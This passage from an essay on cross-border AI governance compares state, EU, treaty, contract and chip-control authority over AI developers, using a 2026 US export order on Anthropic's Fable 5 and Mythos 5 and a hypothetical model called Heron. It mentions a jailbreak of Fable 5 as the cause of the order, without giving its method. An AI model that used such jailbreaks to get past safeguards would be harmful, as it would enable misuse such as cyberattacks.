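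Supporters of a single project have not yet found a convincing way to stop it from ignoring its own checks. A working system in which several countries had to approve each use of the model, not just its storage, would help their case considerably. Signs that a small lead in AI was growing into a large one would help less than they might hope, because such a lead would make competition between developers less likely to last but would also make control of the winner more dangerous.

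For international rules, Cihon and colleagues suggest tracking whether different bodies contradict each other, cooperate, and fill gaps without a central authority telling them to. They would survey experts and use software to compare the bodies' published rules. A network might be enough if institutes in different countries accepted one another's test results and reported incidents promptly. The case for a central body would be much stronger if developers faced incompatible orders from different governments or moved risky work to places where nobody was checking.

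## How far does each kind of authority reach across borders?

A developer can avoid some rules by moving its work abroad, but states have several ways to apply a rule outside their own territory. International law gives them more freedom to make such rules than to enforce them. In a 1927 case about a collision at sea between the French ship *Lotus* and a Turkish ship, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that states have wide freedom to apply their laws to people and events abroad, but that no state may use its power on another's territory without permission. The US Congress could therefore pass a law about a data centre in Frankfurt, but American agents could not go there and shut it down unless Germany agreed.

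A state that wants people abroad to follow its rule needs authority over something closer to home, such as a company's headquarters, sales or suppliers.

| Route | Link to the rule-maker | Example | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Servers, offices or staff on its territory | A Californian court can fine a developer in San Francisco | Move |
| Nationality | A person's citizenship or residence status | The US directive of June 2026 barred foreigners even inside the United States | Hide or change nationality |
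| Effects on the home market | Sales or use there | The EU's AI Act covers an American company that sells a model in France | Stay out of the market |
| Supply chain | A part, tool or design that comes from there | US rules cover chips that a Taiwanese factory makes with American equipment | Find another supplier |
| Contract | Agreement to the terms | A developer's terms of service bind a customer in Nairobi | Get a model elsewhere |
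| Treaty | A state's consent | A country that joined an AI inspectorate would have to admit inspectors | Refuse to join, or leave |

Contracts need the least help from governments to apply across borders. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic changed its terms to exclude companies more than half owned by firms from places it does not serve, such as China, wherever those companies operate. If a provider wins damages in arbitration against a customer who broke the terms, it can ask courts in more than 170 countries to enforce the award under a 1958 convention.

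### Eighteen days without Fable

The US government relied on both location and nationality on 12 June 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about two new models. Fable 5 had gone on general release that week. Mythos 5, available only to selected organisations, was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the government uses to notify a single company confidentially that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation.

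Anthropic now needed a licence to send either model out of the country or to release it to a foreign national anywhere. For this purpose a foreign national is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order covered a Kenyan engineer on a work visa in San Francisco, even if she worked for Anthropic. The order could also apply to people who never logged in to Claude. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned American businesses about internal tools that automatically passed a foreign employee's requests to one of the models.

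Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, including the Americans whom the order allowed to use them. Its other models stayed available.

Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The immediate cause was a jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as narrow and said the demonstration the company had seen found a few minor flaws, all already known, that other public models could also find. The administration considered the jailbreak much more serious. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) recounts that former White House AI adviser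 David Sacks compared the result to a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Neither side published the evidence, so outsiders could not tell who was right.

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to certain "trusted partners", including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both models, and public access began to return the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to tell the government about any malicious activity it found, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models, according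 to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026). The company made these promises to one government, although the models had users around the world.

### Is a prompt from Paris an export?

Lutnick's letter cited two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A regulation lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence users in certain countries.

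Both powers cover exports, and it is unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. When a user in Paris sends a prompt to Fable, the model runs on a server and the user receives only an answer. Rozenshtein considers three things the government might have been controlling. The weights are the easiest to fit into export law because they are the technology itself, but they never leave Anthropic's servers. A control on weights would therefore have affected some of Anthropic's foreign employees but no ordinary customers. Particular answers might also count as controlled technology if they contained information needed for a cyberattack, but most do not. Only a control on access to the running model would justify cutting off every foreigner, and that has the weakest legal basis.

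In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, advised companies that using cloud software remotely was not an export if the user received no source code or technology. Those opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that members thought existing law didn't cover it.

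The government's best reply is that access allows distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. If a Chinese laboratory could copy much of Fable's ability this way, access would be a slow form of export. Harvard Law Review doubts that this argument would persuade a court. Under the regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that a computer runs isn't treated as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

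The order's breadth is also hard to justify. The military intelligence regulation names specific countries, but the order applied to every foreigner in the world, including civilians in allied countries such as Norway. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials real grounds for concern, but finds no precedent for a licence requirement this broad.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, and the government lifted it a week later. Anthropic had complied within hours of the letter, so doubts about the order's legality did not help its users. Lifting the order did not remove the threat. In July the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that no interagency review had preceded the letter. According to S&P Global (2026), he added that companies now knew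 the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the president's voluntary process.

### What could allies do about it?

Foreign governments had very little influence over the order. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reported that Britain asked for an exemption and the White House replied that there was "zero chance". EU officials negotiated with the White House because Anthropic could no longer give them access. Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reported the European Commission's objection that the controls should not discriminate.

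Some of the people affected by the US export ban were trying to prevent cyberattacks. Anthropic had given 200 institutions in 15 countries access to an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for vulnerabilities, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026). A hospital network that had planned its defences around the next version, for example, would suddenly have had to change them.

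A government can keep a foreign model out of its market but has no comparable power to make a foreign company supply one. French President Emmanuel Macron said that France would not buy American models if "you can just flip the switch", but France would struggle to carry out that threat quickly. In DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026), the German economist Clemens Fuest puts Europe's share of the world's AI infrastructure at under 5 percent, against 75 percent for the United States.

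### Does Europe write the rules for California?

The EU reaches foreign developers through its market. Article 2 of the AI Act covers any company that puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2 Scope*). It also covers companies abroad when someone in the EU uses the output of their AI systems. For example, the Act would cover a firm in Nairobi that used an AI system to rank job applicants for an employer in Paris.

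The Act also requires a foreign provider of a general-purpose model to appoint a representative in the EU before selling the model there, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. This gives European officials a local contact. Some open-source providers are exempt from some of the Act's duties, but not if their models pose systemic risk.

Developers can still choose to stay outside the EU AI Act. Suppose a Californian developer sells a model to a Brazilian company, which builds it into a product and sells the product in Spain. The developer generally counts as the model's provider and has to meet the Act's duties. But if it had clearly ruled out such use, the Brazilian company would become the provider, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, which summarises the Commission's guidelines. The duties would then fall on a company that knows far less about the model.

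The EU's rules may still spread beyond where they legally apply, as Mei and Broyde found with global firms. Legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. She calls it *de facto* when companies follow European rules everywhere and *de jure* when other governments copy them. Bradford argues that the *de facto* effect needs a large market, officials able to enforce the rules, and rules stricter than those elsewhere. The rules must also protect people who can't easily move, such as consumers rather than investors, and making a separate version for Europe must be costly.

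Frontier AI only partly meets the last condition. Training is hard to split because it makes more sense for a developer to document one training run to European standards than to pay for a second run just for Europe. Features are much easier to split, since a company can turn off image recognition for users in Europe and leave it on in Brazil. The Brussels effect should therefore be stronger for rules about how developers build and test models than for rules about what the finished product may do.

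EU rules appear to influence AI developers based elsewhere. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, and OpenAI wrote one governance document to satisfy both European and Californian rules. But the AI Act can only partly explain these companies' safety practices, because Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety policies before it passed. Meta refused to sign the code. In 2024 it had also released Llama 3.2 under a licence that barred people and companies based in the EU from using the models that could process images. Europeans could still use products that others had built with those models, but Meta had shown that a large developer could withhold models from the EU.

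Evidence that governments are copying the Act is also mixed. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" systems and requires some foreign companies to appoint a local representative, much as the EU does. Yet among the middle powers that Schwab and colleagues surveyed, only the EU legally required model evaluations. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung expected at least parts of the AI Act to produce both forms of the effect. They thought large American companies selling high-risk systems were especially likely to apply the rules abroad. The EU has since moved to delay those rules, which weakens the forecast because companies now have little reason to adopt them early.

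### Following the chips

The United States has more power over foreign companies through chips. Its foreign direct product rule extends export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. TSMC makes most advanced AI chips at factories in Taiwan that depend on American tools. It may therefore need a US licence to sell a chip to a Chinese customer even if the chip never enters the United States. If TSMC ignored the rule, it could lose the tools it needs to make its next generation of chips.

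For years, Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips under these controls could rent them in another country and use them over the internet. US officials suspected Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, of selling such access (McQue, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, 2026). A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on physical shipments (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

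According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a US export rule requires a supplier anywhere in the world to get a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers later resales and data centres that take on such customers after buying their chips. It still applies if the chips are built into a foreign product.

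"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. One Nvidia H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. That is far too few to train a leading model, but enough to run many copies of an existing one.

The test is who ultimately controls the customer. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese, but a French company with a Chinese employee does not. In June, each user's nationality had mattered. Cloud providers usually know more about who owns a corporate customer than about the nationality of each user, so the November rule should be easier to follow without shutting down the whole service.

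American officials still can't switch off a data centre in Singapore, but they can restrict exports to it. Centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face "future export restrictions". The penalty works because centres will want new chips when their current ones go out of date. It would work less well against a centre that could buy Chinese chips of similar quality.

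In the same rule, the United States formally removed a control on AI model weights that it had announced in January 2025 and stopped enforcing that May. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. That claim seems too strong, because Anthropic's control of its servers was enough to make the June order work. But it holds for downloaded weights. American export regulations also generally exclude software that is already widely published.

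### Certifying countries instead of companies

The United States designed its chip controls alone and can change them without other countries' agreement. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that many countries use trade in a similar way, under jointly agreed rules. They would set up an International AI Organization to write minimum standards for regulating civilian AI and to check whether each country's regulators applied them. The organisation would certify countries, not companies or models, and national regulators would continue to supervise developers.

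Members of the certification scheme would stop importing goods made with AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those countries. A country might have to apply both restrictions to keep its own certificate, so each new member would add to the pressure on those still outside. The scheme is partly based on the ICAO's certification in civil aviation, which works in much the same way.

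A treaty cannot bind a country that has not joined it, but trade rules can make staying out expensive. Suppose a country exports $10 billion of goods a year, members of the organisation buy 60 percent of them, and half of those involve AI. Refusing certification would put $3 billion of sales at risk. If members bought only 10 percent, the country would risk $500 million and might accept that to keep its independence. The scheme therefore needs some large economies as members from the start.

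Customs officers would also struggle to apply a ban on goods made with AI from uncertified countries. An inspector can see whether an aeroplane comes from an uncertified country, but not whether an engineer used a banned model to design a pump. As AI spreads through ordinary work, the rule would come close to banning all trade with those countries. Members would hesitate to impose such a ban on the United States or China, and an excluded country could complain that it broke world trade law. A narrower rule covering AI services and chips would be easier to enforce, though it would put less pressure on countries that sell neither.

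The proposal's best feature is its reliance on local regulators, who have powers no outsider has. Kenyan police, for example, can enter an office in Nairobi and order its owner to delete a model. Certification would give Kenya a reason to keep and use these powers, but Kenya might fairly ask for a vote on the standards first.

### One model, hosted and then released

A hypothetical company in Toronto builds a model called Heron and runs it on servers in Toronto and Frankfurt. A hospital in Nairobi uses Heron to summarise patients' records, and fraudsters in an unknown country use it to write convincing emails. Canada then discovers that Heron can help people break into power stations, and bans it.

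Suppose first that Heron is a hosted model. A Canadian regulator orders the company to stop running it, and engineers shut down the servers in both cities. The order takes effect in Frankfurt because Canada has power over the company that controls what runs there, even though it has none over the building. The hospital and the fraudsters lose Heron the same afternoon, and nobody in Kenya has a say in the decision, just as nobody in Norway did in June.

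If Kenya had issued the ban instead, the company could have blocked Kenyan customers and continued to operate everywhere else. Kenya could punish the hospital for getting around the block, but the ban would not affect the fraudsters. The developer's home state therefore has much more authority over a hosted model than other states do, unless a foreign market is so valuable that the company would withdraw the model worldwide to keep it.

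Suppose the company had published Heron's weights on Monday and Canada had banned the model on Friday. The company deletes its download page, and law-abiding Canadians delete their copies. An American platform that also offers the file may take it down, but a Canadian order does not automatically bind it. The hospital in Nairobi still summarises records with its own copy, and the fraudsters keep theirs.

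| Model of governance | Hosted Heron | Open-weight Heron after release |
|---|---|---|
| State | Canada can stop every copy through the company; other states can close their own markets | Each state can act against copies it finds on its territory |
| Supranational | Members can agree to ban it together, or a body like the EU can order it off their market | Members can act against copies at home, but copies in other countries remain |
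| Corporate | The company can change it, cut off one customer or shut it down | The company can withhold the next version and sue over the licence |
| Joint project | The owners can vote to stop it or use a shared kill switch | The owners can stop further releases, but the switch does not work on other people's machines |
| Commons | The community has a say only if it controls the servers | The community can refuse help, updates and shared computing time |
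| Civil society | Groups can sue the company or press it to act | Groups can warn users and ask platforms to remove copies |

Chip controls would not change the open-weight column much. If Heron had a trillion parameters and each took up one byte, its weights would fill 1,000 gigabytes and fit on sixteen H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. The limit in the November rule, about 760 chips, would be enough to run more than forty copies. Chip controls can make it hard to train Heron's successor or offer Heron to millions of people, but a gang that needs only one copy can rent the machines.

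If hackers stole Heron's weights and distributed them, the hosted version would also become close to the open-weight one. Canada's order would still bind the company but would not affect the stolen copies. Every government's power over a hosted model therefore depends on good security, which gives foreign governments an interest in how well a Toronto company protects its computers.

### Territory, product and person

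Authority that comes from public office can mostly be enforced only within its own territory. Canada can raid an office in Toronto, the EU can rely on the courts of 27 countries, and a treaty body depends on what its members are willing to do at home. Market rules such as the AI Act cover foreign companies, but the EU would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no sales or assets in Europe.

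Other kinds of authority follow the product or the company across borders. Chip controls still apply when a chip's owner resells it abroad, and a developer controls a hosted model in every country where customers use it, as long as nobody else gets the weights. An open-weight model's licence also applies abroad, though it is hard to enforce. Shareholders in a joint project can use their votes to direct the company wherever it operates, but they cannot control a model it has already released.

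The June order applied according to a person's nationality, even to an engineer in San Francisco. The November rule depends on who a company's parent is, and a contract binds whoever signed it. An open-source community can likewise bind its members wherever they live, as long as they want to remain members. These rules require someone to identify the user. A host can try to do this when a customer opens an account, but a person can run a downloaded model at home without giving a name.

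Expertise and moral principle cross borders most easily. An evaluator in Nairobi can publish a warning about Heron that persuades hospitals in Canada to stop using it, without asking either government's permission. The fraudsters can ignore the same warning. Police where they live could seize their copy, but would first have to know the fraudsters were there.
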